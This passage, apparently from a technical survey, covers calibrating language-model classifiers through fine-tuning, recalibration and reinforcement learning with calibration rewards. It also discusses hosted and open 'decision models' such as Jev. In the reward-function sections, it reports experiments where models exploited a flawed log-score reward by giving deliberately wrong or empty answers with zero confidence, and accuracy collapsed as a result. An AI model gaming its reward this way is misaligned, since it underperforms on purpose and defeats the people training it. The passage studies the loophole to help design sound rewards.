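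More training data doesn't necessarily prevent this. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) fine-tuned a small model on different shares of one dataset. The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 points when it was trained on 5% of the data and by 6.6 points when it was trained on all of it. The ECE rose and fell as the training set grew, by about as much as it varied between repeated runs.

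Fine-tuning can also change how well a confidence measure works on longer text. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 216 combinations of models, tasks and measures, and found that calibration got worse after fine-tuning in 112 and better in 104. Measures based on token probabilities tended towards overconfidence, while those based on agreement between samples tended towards underconfidence. A correction fitted before fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to suit the fine-tuned model.

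### Early stopping, label smoothing and ensembles

Early stopping means checking the held-out log loss at intervals and keeping the version of the model with the lowest loss. The second row of the table shows that version.

Label smoothing mixes each label with a uniform distribution over the answers, as *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes. For a yes/no question with a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target is 0.95 for a positive example and 0.05 for a negative one. The loss on a positive example is then lowest at a score of 0.95, so training no longer pushes the score towards 1.

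However, smoothing also shifts probabilities that are already correct. A rate of 0.1 has the same effect as the 5% labelling errors discussed earlier, so a message with a true probability of 0.01 gets an average target of about 0.06. Smoothing at this rate is unsuitable for rare events unless recalibration afterwards undoes the shift. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* recommends smoothing for instruction tuning but finds settings where it has little effect, which it links to the sizes of the model's hidden layers and vocabulary.

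An ensemble averages the scores of several fine-tuned models. Models trained with different random seeds may all fit the training data but score unfamiliar messages differently. If three of them give a message 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30, the average of 0.75 reflects that difference. The compute needed to run the classifier grows with the number of models.

Bayesian versions of LoRA reduce the computation needed for training by learning a distribution over adapters and drawing several from it. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tested one on a sentence-completion task with a small training set, where ordinary fine-tuning made Llama 2 7B very overconfident. With four samples, the Bayesian version had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE of the methods compared, and correcting the ordinary model's scores did not match it on either measure. In *BaLoRA*, Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) report uncertainty estimates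 that tracked errors better than those from an ensemble of separately trained adapters. But the task was predicting a physical property of materials, so the result is weak evidence about classifying text.

Another option is to restrict what training can change. In *HypeLoRA*, Trojan and Gebala (2026) tested RoBERTa, an older model, and found that LoRA gave about as good calibration as training all the weights. Freezing one of LoRA's two matrices lowered the ECE further but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

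### Fine-tuning followed by recalibration

The simplest remedy is to finish fine-tuning and then correct the overconfidence. The correction must be fitted on examples that the model has not trained on. The fine-tuned model already looks calibrated on its training data, so a temperature fitted there would be close to 1 and change little. But setting examples aside leaves fewer for training.

Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, propose a way to use all the labels for both purposes:

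1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the labelled examples and fit a temperature to its scores on the other 30%.
2. Fine-tune the original model again, this time on all the examples.
3. Apply the temperature from the first step to the new model's scores.

This assumes that the two fine-tuned models are overconfident to a similar degree. It also means training twice.

They tested the procedure with Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B on five tasks. One was judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, and the other four were sorting news articles, encyclopedia entries, newsgroup posts and bank customers' questions into 4 to 77 categories. They divided each log loss by the log loss of always predicting the base rates, so a value above 1 means the model did worse than a forecast that ignores the text. Without adaptation, Llama scored above 1 on four tasks and Qwen on three. The worst value was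 3.62, for Qwen on the bank questions.

The table shows this relative log loss for film reviews, the only two-class task, with 32 and 512 labelled examples. The recalibration in the second row fits a slope and an intercept, like Platt scaling.

| Method | Llama, 32 labels | Llama, 512 labels | Qwen, 32 labels | Qwen, 512 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
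| Recalibration only | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning only | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuning with early stopping | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuning, then temperature | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

Fine-tuning Llama on 32 examples cut its error rate from about 27% to 9%. Its log loss was still no better than that of a constant forecast because it was far too confident in its remaining errors, which is the main problem with fine-tuning. Temperature scaling then lowered its log loss relative to the constant forecast from 1.00 to 0.60. Recalibrating Llama without fine-tuning barely helped, because its original scores separated good reviews from bad ones poorly.

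Before fine-tuning, Qwen was already correct about 94% of the time. With 512 labels, correcting its original scores worked as well as fine-tuning it and adding a temperature, and the error rates were almost the same. A team with a capable model that already handles its yes/no question well may therefore gain nothing from fine-tuning.

Estienne and colleagues conclude that the combined method was best in every test, but with Qwen and 32 labels, every method did worse than leaving the scores alone, and the combined method did worst. The likely reason is that 30% of 32 is only about ten reviews. At Qwen's accuracy, more than half of such samples would contain no reviews that Qwen misclassified, and in those samples making the scores more extreme gives the lowest loss.

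Fine-tuning had a much clearer advantage when there were many categories. On the bank questions, with about 2,500 labels, Qwen's relative loss was 0.58 with recalibration alone and 0.10 with the combined method.

Fine-tuning also changes which correction works best. Before fine-tuning, the correction needed an intercept as well as a slope, and a temperature alone did clearly worse. After fine-tuning, a temperature alone was best. This suggests that training had already corrected the models' lean towards particular answers and left only overconfidence. These results apply when the prompt and the kind of text stay the same as in training.

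### Frozen and fine-tuned Qwen models

The benefit of fine-tuning also depends on how good the model already is. Li and Wagle compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3.5-4B on the 231 decisions mentioned earlier, none of which were in the training data. One training set had about 95,000 examples. Roughly half were about recognising what a customer wants (the intent), and none were yes/no questions. Another had 12,000 examples covering intents, reasoning and long documents.

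| Model and training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, frozen | 56.7% | 0.278 |
| 0.6B, intent set | 53.7% | 0.204 |
| 0.6B, mixed set | 58.0% | 0.118 |
| 4B, frozen | 81.4% | 0.057 |
| 4B, intent set | 74.9% | 0.134 |
| 4B, mixed set | 80.1% | 0.070 |
| 4B, mixed set with LoRA | 84.0% | 0.050 |

The small model's ECE fell by more than half on the mixed set, but its accuracy barely changed. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from less extreme scores. Temperature scaling could have produced these with far fewer labels, but the study did not test it.

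For the 4B model, the ECEs of 0.050, 0.057 and 0.070 are too close to rank on 231 decisions, especially as each model was trained only once. The result is clearer on a larger group of benchmarks, where training all the weights raised the 4B model's average ECE with every training set, from 0.058 to between 0.067 and 0.101. *Large Decision Models* likewise finds that strong models gain less from fine-tuning. A 27B model reached 97% of its fine-tuned accuracy without any training on decisions.

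Training on the intent set biased the 4B model towards "yes". The right answer was "yes" for 35 of the 74 yes/no questions. The frozen model answered "yes" 36 times and the fine-tuned model 49 times, and the right answer was "no" in ten of the fine-tuned model's eleven new errors. Its average confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.60 to 0.73. Its loss on held-out examples from one of the intent datasets fell from 0.65 to 0.001, so early stopping on that data would not have revealed the problem.

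The lean toward "yes" appeared after only 100 training steps, which suggests that the content of the data caused it, rather than the length of training. Adding reasoning questions, some with balanced true, false and unknown answers, reduced the number of "yes" answers to 44 and the ECE to 0.067. But tripling the number of short reasoning examples lowered accuracy on long documents, and adding long documents to the original mix restored it. A fine-tuning set therefore needs examples of both answers, in realistic proportions, and inputs as long as those the classifier will receive in use.

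### Protecting the model's other abilities

A company may want to use the same model as a classifier and as a chat assistant. Li and Wagle's training loss compares the allowed answers only with each other, so it does not prevent the model's other behaviour from changing. They therefore add KL penalties for moving away from the original model's total probability for the allowed answers, its relative probabilities for all other tokens at the answer position, and its next-token predictions at the start of the reply and just after the answer.

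Without the penalties, the 4B model still chose sensible answers, but it kept writing after answering on 69 of the 231 decisions. This never happened with full-strength penalties. Out of 560 chat replies, the 0.6B model without penalties failed to finish 20 that the original model had finished. Ordinary benchmark scores did not reveal either problem.

The penalties were still needed with LoRA. Without them, the small model's chat replies failed to end even more often with LoRA than with full training. For the 4B model with LoRA, ECE was also slightly lower with the penalties (0.050) than without them (0.070), although chance could explain the difference. The penalties more than double the training time. A team that only reads the answer token can probably do without them, and a team that keeps the LoRA weights in a separate file can turn those weights off for other uses.

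### Training a model to judge its own answers

When a model reasons first or answers in free text, there is often no single answer token whose probability is useful. A team can instead mark a sample of the model's answers as right or wrong and train the model to predict those marks. *Certainty robustness* (2026) credits Kadavath and colleagues (2022) with pioneering asking a model whether its own answer is correct. According to *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), that group also trained a classification head for this purpose, and another group trained models to state their confidence in words. Such training is useful because, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, instruction-tuned models are too confident in answers that appear as their own.

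The model that judges an answer can be different from the one that gave it. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains a model on records of questions and a named model's answers to predict "yes" or "no" for whether each answer was right. One version predicts from the question alone whether the named model will get it right, which is enough to decide in advance whether to send the question to a stronger model.

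Training a model to state a percentage needs a different loss, since nobody knows the right percentage for a single answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score. If the model gives probability q_k to the token for k percent, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a Brier score over these tokens is

loss = Σ q_k · (k/100 − y)²

The expected loss is lowest when the model outputs the true probability, as with the ordinary Brier score. Here, that means putting all of its token probability on the closest percentage, which is 67% for an answer with a 0.667 chance of being right.

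A yes/no classifier that answers immediately is simpler to train on the question's own labels. Calibrated confidence in an answer doesn't guarantee a calibrated probability of "yes", and the marks describe one version of the model, so they become outdated when its answers change. Self-judgement can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* fine-tunes models before this stage to state a wide range of confidence values, because otherwise they rarely state any but a few high ones.

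### Calibration-aware fine-tuning of aligned models

Fine-tuning can also correct the overconfidence that preference training causes. Xiao and colleagues trained the four poorly calibrated models described earlier on 3,000 exam questions and tested two methods. The first, called calibration-aware fine-tuning, uses ordinary log loss on the answer letter. They left out an extra calibration term because it made little difference.

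The second, regularised version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, which raises accuracy but makes the model overconfident again. To counter this, it repeatedly sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence during training, measures the accuracy in each bin, and adds a penalty for the squared distance between the model's confidence and that accuracy.

The table shows averages over the four models. The test questions came either from the same exams as the training questions or from a different science exam.

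| Method | ECE, same exams | ECE, other exam | Accuracy, same exams | Accuracy, other exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.174 | 0.118 | 58% | 68% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.080 | 0.076 | 58% | 68% |
| Label smoothing | 0.150 | 0.086 | 60% | 66% |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.045 | 0.042 | 60% | 73% |
| Regularised version | 0.083 | 0.075 | 78% | 72% |

Calibration-aware fine-tuning beat temperature scaling on average, and the advantage carried over to the other exam. The quality of the models' chat replies stayed about the same. However, Xiao and colleagues did not test temperature scaling after fine-tuning or a correction with intercepts, so a simpler method may have achieved some of the gain. Label smoothing helped only a little.

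The regularised version gained 20 points of accuracy on the same exams but did no better than the first method on the other exam, so most of what it learned was specific to the training source. Training on the penalty alone reduced a model to random guessing, with an accuracy of 25% and an ECE near zero.

Xiao and colleagues argue that a model can't be perfectly calibrated above a certain accuracy. This limit can't apply to recalibration, because giving every prediction a confidence equal to the model's accuracy always yields an ECE of zero, even if that confidence is useless.

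### Labels, cost and upkeep

A two-parameter correction needs about 20 examples of the rarer answer. How many labels fine-tuning needs is much harder to predict. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights. With 100 labels, the fine-tuned model beat the hosted decision model Jev by 8.5 points of F1 on the tone of financial news and by 7.0 points on hate speech. DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, needed anything from 100 labels to more than the whole training set, depending on the task.

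*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found a similar range for the open decision model Laya. With 250 labels, Laya overtook Jev on financial tweets and fake news, but it needed 8,000 to match Jev on news headlines. Even the largest of these runs took less than a minute on one graphics processor, so the main expense is the labels. A team can only find out how many it needs by training on increasing numbers of them.

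Methods that use less compute can be strong competitors to fine-tuning. Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, fine-tuned two small decision models on up to 587 labelled emails from one inbox. The models did not beat a logistic regression on word counts by the margin set in advance, and they took 306 and 1,681 milliseconds per question, while the regression took less than one. However, the regression never predicted the two rarest categories.

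*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) looked at 13 cases where Jev did worse than a published classifier. Recalibrating Jev cost four cents and closed a median of 23% of the gap, and using more than about 100 labels helped little. Fine-tuning a small text classifier closed 59%. An automated search for better questions closed 72% and cost $1.66, but it used between 876 and 1,500 labels, including those used to choose the best question. So it makes sense to improve the prompt before training anything.

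Some tasks don't benefit from fine-tuning. Rafe and Das found that fine-tuned models were more accurate on workflow decisions and intents, but not on predicting whether a discussion will turn into personal attacks. No model separated the two outcomes well on that task.

Fine-tuning also takes more work to maintain. If a moderation rule changes, the old examples need new labels whichever method a team uses. If only the prompt or the underlying model changes, the team can rerun the labelled examples and refit a two-parameter correction in seconds, whereas a fine-tuned classifier needs another round of training, a new temperature and new tests for bias towards one answer. Some hosted models don't allow fine-tuning. The extra work is worthwhile mainly when AUROC is still too low for the task after a reasonable attempt at improving the prompt, and when a test on separate data shows that fine-tuning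 beats recalibrating the original scores with the same labels.

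## Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

Developers who train a model to reason before it answers usually give it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward sharpens the model's answer probabilities and doesn't reward it for expressing doubt. A calibration reward can train the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. For a yes/no question with known labels, however, supervised training leads to the same probabilities with less noise.

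### Paying for an honest confidence

Suppose a model gives an answer and then states its confidence, q. If the answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the correctness-only reward averages 0.7 whether the model states 0.1, 0.7 or 1.0. As with the benchmarks described earlier, the average reward for guessing is always at least as high as the reward for answering "I don't know".

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With c = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

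reward = c − (q − c)²

A model that states 0.7 earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 if it is right and −0.49 if it is wrong. If its chance of being right really is 0.7, the average is 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49. Stating 1.0 earns 1 or −1, for an average of only 0.40. More generally, for an answer with probability p of being right,

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The remaining term, p², rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

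The correctness part of the reward is necessary for that choice. If the reward were just the negative squared error and the true probability of yes were 0.7, answering "yes" with confidence 0.7 and "no" with confidence 0.3 would both average −0.21. The two replies imply the same probability of yes, but a program that reads only the answer would act differently on them.

### When a wrong answer pays better

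If the log score replaces the squared error in the reward, choosing the most likely answer may no longer be best. The reward is then 1 + log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. For any given answer, it is still best to state the true probability. But if the model's best guess has a 0.5 chance of being right, stating 0.5 earns 0.31 when the guess is right and −0.69 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.19. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, earns more, since log 1 = 0.

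The table shows the average reward for a model that always states its true chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | Squared error (RLCR) | Squared error, double weight | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward on average than an honest guess with less than about a 0.65 chance of being right. Doubling the weight of the squared error creates the same problem for guesses with less than a 0.5 chance, so a bounded penalty can also favor deliberately wrong answers if it is too large compared with the reward for a right answer.

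Damani and colleagues' proof depends on one condition: at every stated confidence q, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The log reward violates this condition at low confidence. At q = 0.1, a right answer earns −1.30 and a wrong one −0.11. Because log q has no lower limit, no fixed bonus for being right can prevent this at every confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) construct a reward that meets the condition even though its penalty for confident mistakes is unlimited. It gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The log reward therefore fails because it also penalizes right answers without limit as confidence falls, while an unlimited penalty for confident mistakes is harmless in theory.

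The loophole also requires an answer that is sure to be wrong. For an open question, the model can write "unknown" or nonsense. When "yes" and "no" are the only permitted answers, usually neither is sure to be wrong, because if "yes" has a 0.4 chance of being right, "no" has a 0.6 chance. The log penalty is the same for both answers when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right, so the more likely answer gets the higher reward. The loophole is still available if the program accepts "unclear" or a malformed reply and treats it as an ordinary wrong answer.

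### RLCR compared with a separate classifier

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to create uncertainty. The model reasoned, answered, discussed possible errors and then stated its confidence.

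They compared RLCR with correctness-only training, and with a second 7B model trained with log loss to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. The table shows results on HotpotQA and averages over six unfamiliar datasets covering general knowledge, maths, science and common sense.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Brier score, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | Brier score, unfamiliar |
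|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. But always stating a confidence of 62%, roughly the model's accuracy, would also give an ECE near zero, with a Brier score of 0.24. RLCR's Brier score of 0.21 is only slightly better, so most of its improvement over correctness-only training could have come from lowering the average confidence.

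Simple recalibration might have done as well as RLCR on these questions. The average probability of the correctness-trained model's answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36, but it ranked right answers above wrong ones 72% of the time, compared with 69% for RLCR's stated confidence. Platt scaling, which the main comparison does not include, would have preserved that ranking and probably removed most of the calibration error.

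RLCR has a clearer advantage on the unfamiliar datasets, where its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the token probability and 58% for the classifier. Recalibration can't close that gap. Still, RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on these datasets is far too high for anyone who needs usable probabilities.

The averages also include CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test on which the correctness-trained model looked well calibrated by coincidence. The model stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything, and all the methods were right about 90% of the time on this test.

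A second experiment used 15,000 maths problems for training. The ECE on maths tests was 0.26 after correctness-only training and 0.10 with either the classifier or RLCR. The classifier separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. RLCR matched this after a short round of supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples of how to discuss uncertainty. However, the fine-tuned version's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR, and it often found the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. One extra instruction in the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

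The reward improved calibration more than the written discussion of uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the discussion, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model to include one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also produced lower ECE than correctness-only training in other models, with 0.09 versus 0.38 for OLMo-2-7B but only 0.23 versus 0.36 for Qwen3-8B.

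The classifier's drawback is that every answer requires running two large models. A team that can't retrain its reasoning model may still prefer the classifier, since it leaves the answers unchanged.

### Rewarding Doubt and fixed answers

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) use the log score as the reward. The model first writes an answer, which then stays fixed, and the reward changes only how the model generates its confidence. This prevents the model from earning more by choosing a wrong answer, which the log score could otherwise allow. To avoid an infinite penalty, the researchers move confidences of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inwards before calculating the reward.

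Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA. Before training, the model was right 63% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.346 and an AUROC of 0.59. They report that training substantially improved calibration, including on tasks the model had not trained on. They designed the method to leave accuracy unchanged.

Among their baselines, agreement between several sampled answers had an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.82 without any training, although it takes more computation per question. Two other baselines, earlier methods that retrain the reward model to stop favouring confident wording, had ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361, about the same as the untrained model's.

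Damani and colleagues tested a similar approach with the squared error, starting from their correctness-trained model. When the reward affected only the discussion and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. ECE was 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 on the unfamiliar datasets, both somewhat worse than RLCR's. When the same reward affected the whole output, accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

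When only the confidence is trained, the answer is fixed, so the program can check it and label it right or wrong. Training then doesn't require trial and error to find a good confidence. ConfTuner's supervised Brier loss, described earlier, trains stated percentages on labels of this kind.

Rewarding Doubt has the model state its confidence as an integer from 0 to 10, so the lowest level above zero is 10%. That scale is adequate for trivia questions, but it is too coarse to distinguish a 1% chance from a 4% chance that a message breaks a rule.

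### Comparing reward functions

Tan and colleagues tested the loophole on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B with a range of rewards on questions from HotpotQA and two sets of maths problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on some of the tests. For "HotpotQA, modified", they removed two source paragraphs at random, so some questions lack the facts needed to answer them.

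| Reward | HotpotQA, modified, easy | HotpotQA, modified, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% | 53% | 32% |
| Squared error (RLCR) | 63% | 20% | 51% | 31% |
| Squared error, double weight | 53% | 10% | 0% | 32% |
| Log score | 20% | 2% | 0% | 27% |
| Log score, weight 0.19 | 63% | 21% | 53% | 31% |
| q if right, q + log(1 − q) if wrong | 61% | 19% | 33% | 32% |

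With the double-weight squared error, accuracy on the modified HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. One would expect this if the model gives up when its chance of success is low, and it did sometimes reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The model gave up entirely on DeepMath but barely changed on BigMath. Rewards with only a calibration term led to accuracy near zero on every dataset.

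Damani and colleagues had found that a 7B model trained with the log reward always gave up in an artificial guessing game that accepted an invalid answer, as the theory predicts. But on HotpotQA, the same reward gave an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07. A smaller model did exploit the loophole on similar questions, so one successful run is weak evidence that a flawed reward is safe.

Reducing the log score's weight to 0.19 solved the problem in these tests. At that weight, a right answer earns more than a wrong one at any confidence between about 0.5% and 99.5%, so limiting the stated confidence to this range closes the loophole. The reward in the last row has no loophole in theory, but accuracy on DeepMath still fell from 53% to 33%. A reward without a loophole guarantees only that the best possible policy is honest and accurate, and training may not reach that policy.

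On BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B was most overconfident when trained with the correctness-only reward, and well calibrated when trained with either RLCR or the reward in the last row. Tan and colleagues also designed proper rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly leaned toward the error that was penalized less. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which often produced badly formatted replies. These proper rewards are all highest on average when the model reports the true probability, so differences in their results reflect how training approaches that optimum.

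### Half the gradient of the Brier score

In the methods so far, the model writes its confidence as text. A yes/no classifier that reads its score from the answer tokens already has a probability, and a simple reward can train that probability directly. The program samples an answer a from the model's probabilities and pays

reward = c_a − p_a

where p_a is the probability that the model gave the answer, and c_a is 1 if it was right and 0 otherwise. A right answer earns more if the model thought it unlikely, and a wrong one costs more if the model thought it likely.

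Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, show what this reward does on average, crediting the observation to Anthony Maio, the developer of a small open decision model called eve-rlcd. The basic reinforcement learning algorithm, REINFORCE, changes the weights in proportion to the reward times the gradient of log p_a. To find the average change, one multiplies by the probability of sampling each answer and adds up:

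Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇log p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)²

The first step holds because p_a ∇log p_a = ∇p_a. The last expression is minus half the gradient of Brier's original score, and the sign is negative because training lowers the score. For yes/no answers, the original score is 2(s − y)², twice the usual (s − y)², so the average update follows the full negative gradient of the usual score.

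In the example with 1,000 messages, 70% of the top group break the rule, but their score is 0.95. The average gradient with respect to the score is 2 × (0.70 − 0.95) = −0.5, so training lowers the score until it reaches 0.70, where the gradient is zero. With the correctness-only reward, the average gradient is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 whatever the score is, so training pushes the score towards 1. Subtracting p_a from this reward is enough to make it correct overconfidence instead of causing it.

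The program has to treat p_a in the reward as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient. If it also differentiates the reward, the best score for a message with a true probability of 0.70 is 0.60.

### The supervised alternative

When the label is known, the program doesn't need to sample an answer. It has the probabilities of both answers, so it can calculate the average gradient exactly, which is ordinary supervised training on the Brier score. Suppose a message breaks the rule and has a score of 0.95. The sampled gradient with respect to the score is about 0.05 when the model samples "yes" and 1 in the 5% of cases when it samples "no", which averages to 0.10. Supervised training uses 0.10 every time, with no extra computation.

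Supervised training also allows a choice of loss. For a harmless message with a score of 0.999, the gradient with respect to the log-odds is 0.999 for log loss but only about 0.002 for the Brier score. The sampled reward also gives a small gradient on average in such cases, so it may be slow to correct an instruction-tuned model whose wrong answers start out near 0 or 1. With log loss, however, a few wrong labels can have a large influence. Antunes and colleagues therefore train on the sum of log loss and the Brier score.

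Their argument for supervised training relies on the equation above, since they did not train the same model both ways. Their results show that training on proper scores doesn't guarantee calibration on new examples. On synthetic multiple-choice decisions held out from training, their model had an ECE of 0.188, and fitting a temperature lowered it to 0.033. On yes/no questions, the temperature raised the ECE from 0.012 to 0.030, but those questions were almost perfectly separable, so the result is weak evidence about harder ones. Reinforcement learning with a proper reward would have the same optimum on the training examples, and it could overfit them too.

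For a yes/no classifier that answers immediately, a team with labels can therefore use the fine-tuning and recalibration described earlier instead of reinforcement learning.

### Where reinforcement learning is still needed

If the model reasons before answering, there are too many possible reasoning texts to average the probability of "yes" over all of them, so training has to sample some and make the useful ones more likely. The reward for each sampled text can be a proper score of the probability that follows it. The last step, from the reasoning to the answer token, can still use the exact supervised gradient. RLCR is worth considering for this kind of model, and the natural baseline to compare it with is correctness-only training followed by recalibration on held-out answers.

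Reinforcement learning also suits tasks where the outcome is known only for the action taken. Antunes and colleagues give the example of a court document sent to one of many departments. If the department returns it, the system learns that this choice was wrong, but not which department was right. The reward c_a − p_a needs only that information, as long as the system samples departments according to its probabilities. If it always picks the most likely one, it learns nothing about the others.

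A model answering yes/no questions rarely needs to try both answers during training, because learning that "yes" was wrong also reveals that "no" was right. Training is harder when one of the actions prevents the outcome from being observed. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the customer would have repaid it. No reward function can supply the missing outcome, so the bank has to approve some loans it would otherwise refuse, or get labels from another source.

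### Jev and reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions

Jev, the hosted decision model described earlier, is the best-known example of reinforcement learning used for calibration. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, Diogo Almeida, Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng founded TypeSafe AI in 2024. Almeida had worked at OpenAI on training language models from human feedback.

Almeida (2026) announced the model Jev on 14 September 2026 in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*. He describes a new architecture, a sampler that produces all answers in parallel, and a training method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD). Almeida reports that Jev is about as capable as existing language models on quick decisions and 40 to 200 times faster, with response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free.

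Almeida also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true only in the sense that it always returns one of the permitted answers. That answer can still be wrong. Customers can easily check speed and price, and Almeida invites them to.

The claim about calibration is less precise. The announcement defines "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes a correct ranking. The invented classifier with 1,000 messages meets that definition despite an ECE of 0.13. AI Engineer describes RLCD's aim more strictly, saying that answers with a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. Independent tests have found departures from this. For instance, *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) found that answers with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 44% of the time.

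TypeSafe AI has published little that would explain such results. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence, notes that the company has not disclosed the architecture, training data or reward. The company says only that Jev is "neither small nor an LLM". It gives no results on public benchmarks and instead compares Jev's decisions with the average answer of two leading language models. This comparison measures agreement with those models, including any mistakes they share, so it can't establish how often Jev is right.

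Outsiders have therefore had to guess at the method. *What Is RLCD?* (Zhang, 2026) interprets it as an extension of the reward models used in preference training. Those models compare two replies. Extending the comparison to a list of options gives a probability for each option, and a Brier score could then keep the probabilities calibrated. This design is plausible, but TypeSafe AI has published nothing that confirms it.

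In open imitations, the name RLCD refers to several different methods. *UniJev* (2026) lists about ten, which differ in their rewards, in how they estimate the gradient and in what they learn from. Eve-rlcd samples an option and uses the reward c_a − p_a. Laya adds random noise to the logits and uses a proper score of the resulting probabilities as the reward. NanoJev estimates the Brier score from pairs of samples.

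Laya's noise can shift the optimum slightly. With a log score and log-odds noise with a standard deviation of 1, a message with a true probability of 0.90 would get a score of about 0.93 once the noise is switched off. Recalibration can correct this.

Some imitations are closer to supervised training. *PsyJev* (2026), a model for psychological judgments, uses pathwise gradients, meaning it differentiates the reward itself instead of relying only on which samples scored well. This is possible because a proper score is a smooth function of the model's probabilities. Another method in *UniJev*'s list mixes exact and sampled gradients.

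OpenJev-RLCD, built on Qwen3-1.7B, has a better reason to use reinforcement learning, because it samples a written rationale before the option probabilities are read. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says the model reproduces Jev's three training stages, but nobody outside TypeSafe AI can verify this while the recipe is unpublished. The guide also reports the developers' argument that calibration training may require updating all the weights because LoRA may be too restrictive. Li and Wagle's results with supervised LoRA training, described earlier, give some reason to doubt that LoRA is too restrictive in general.

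## Whether calibration holds on new data

Calibration depends on the data source as well as the model, because the share of messages with a given score that break the rule depends on who writes the messages and what the rule is. A classifier can be well calibrated at one company and badly calibrated at another, or lose its calibration over a few months, even if the model doesn't change.

### How the data can change

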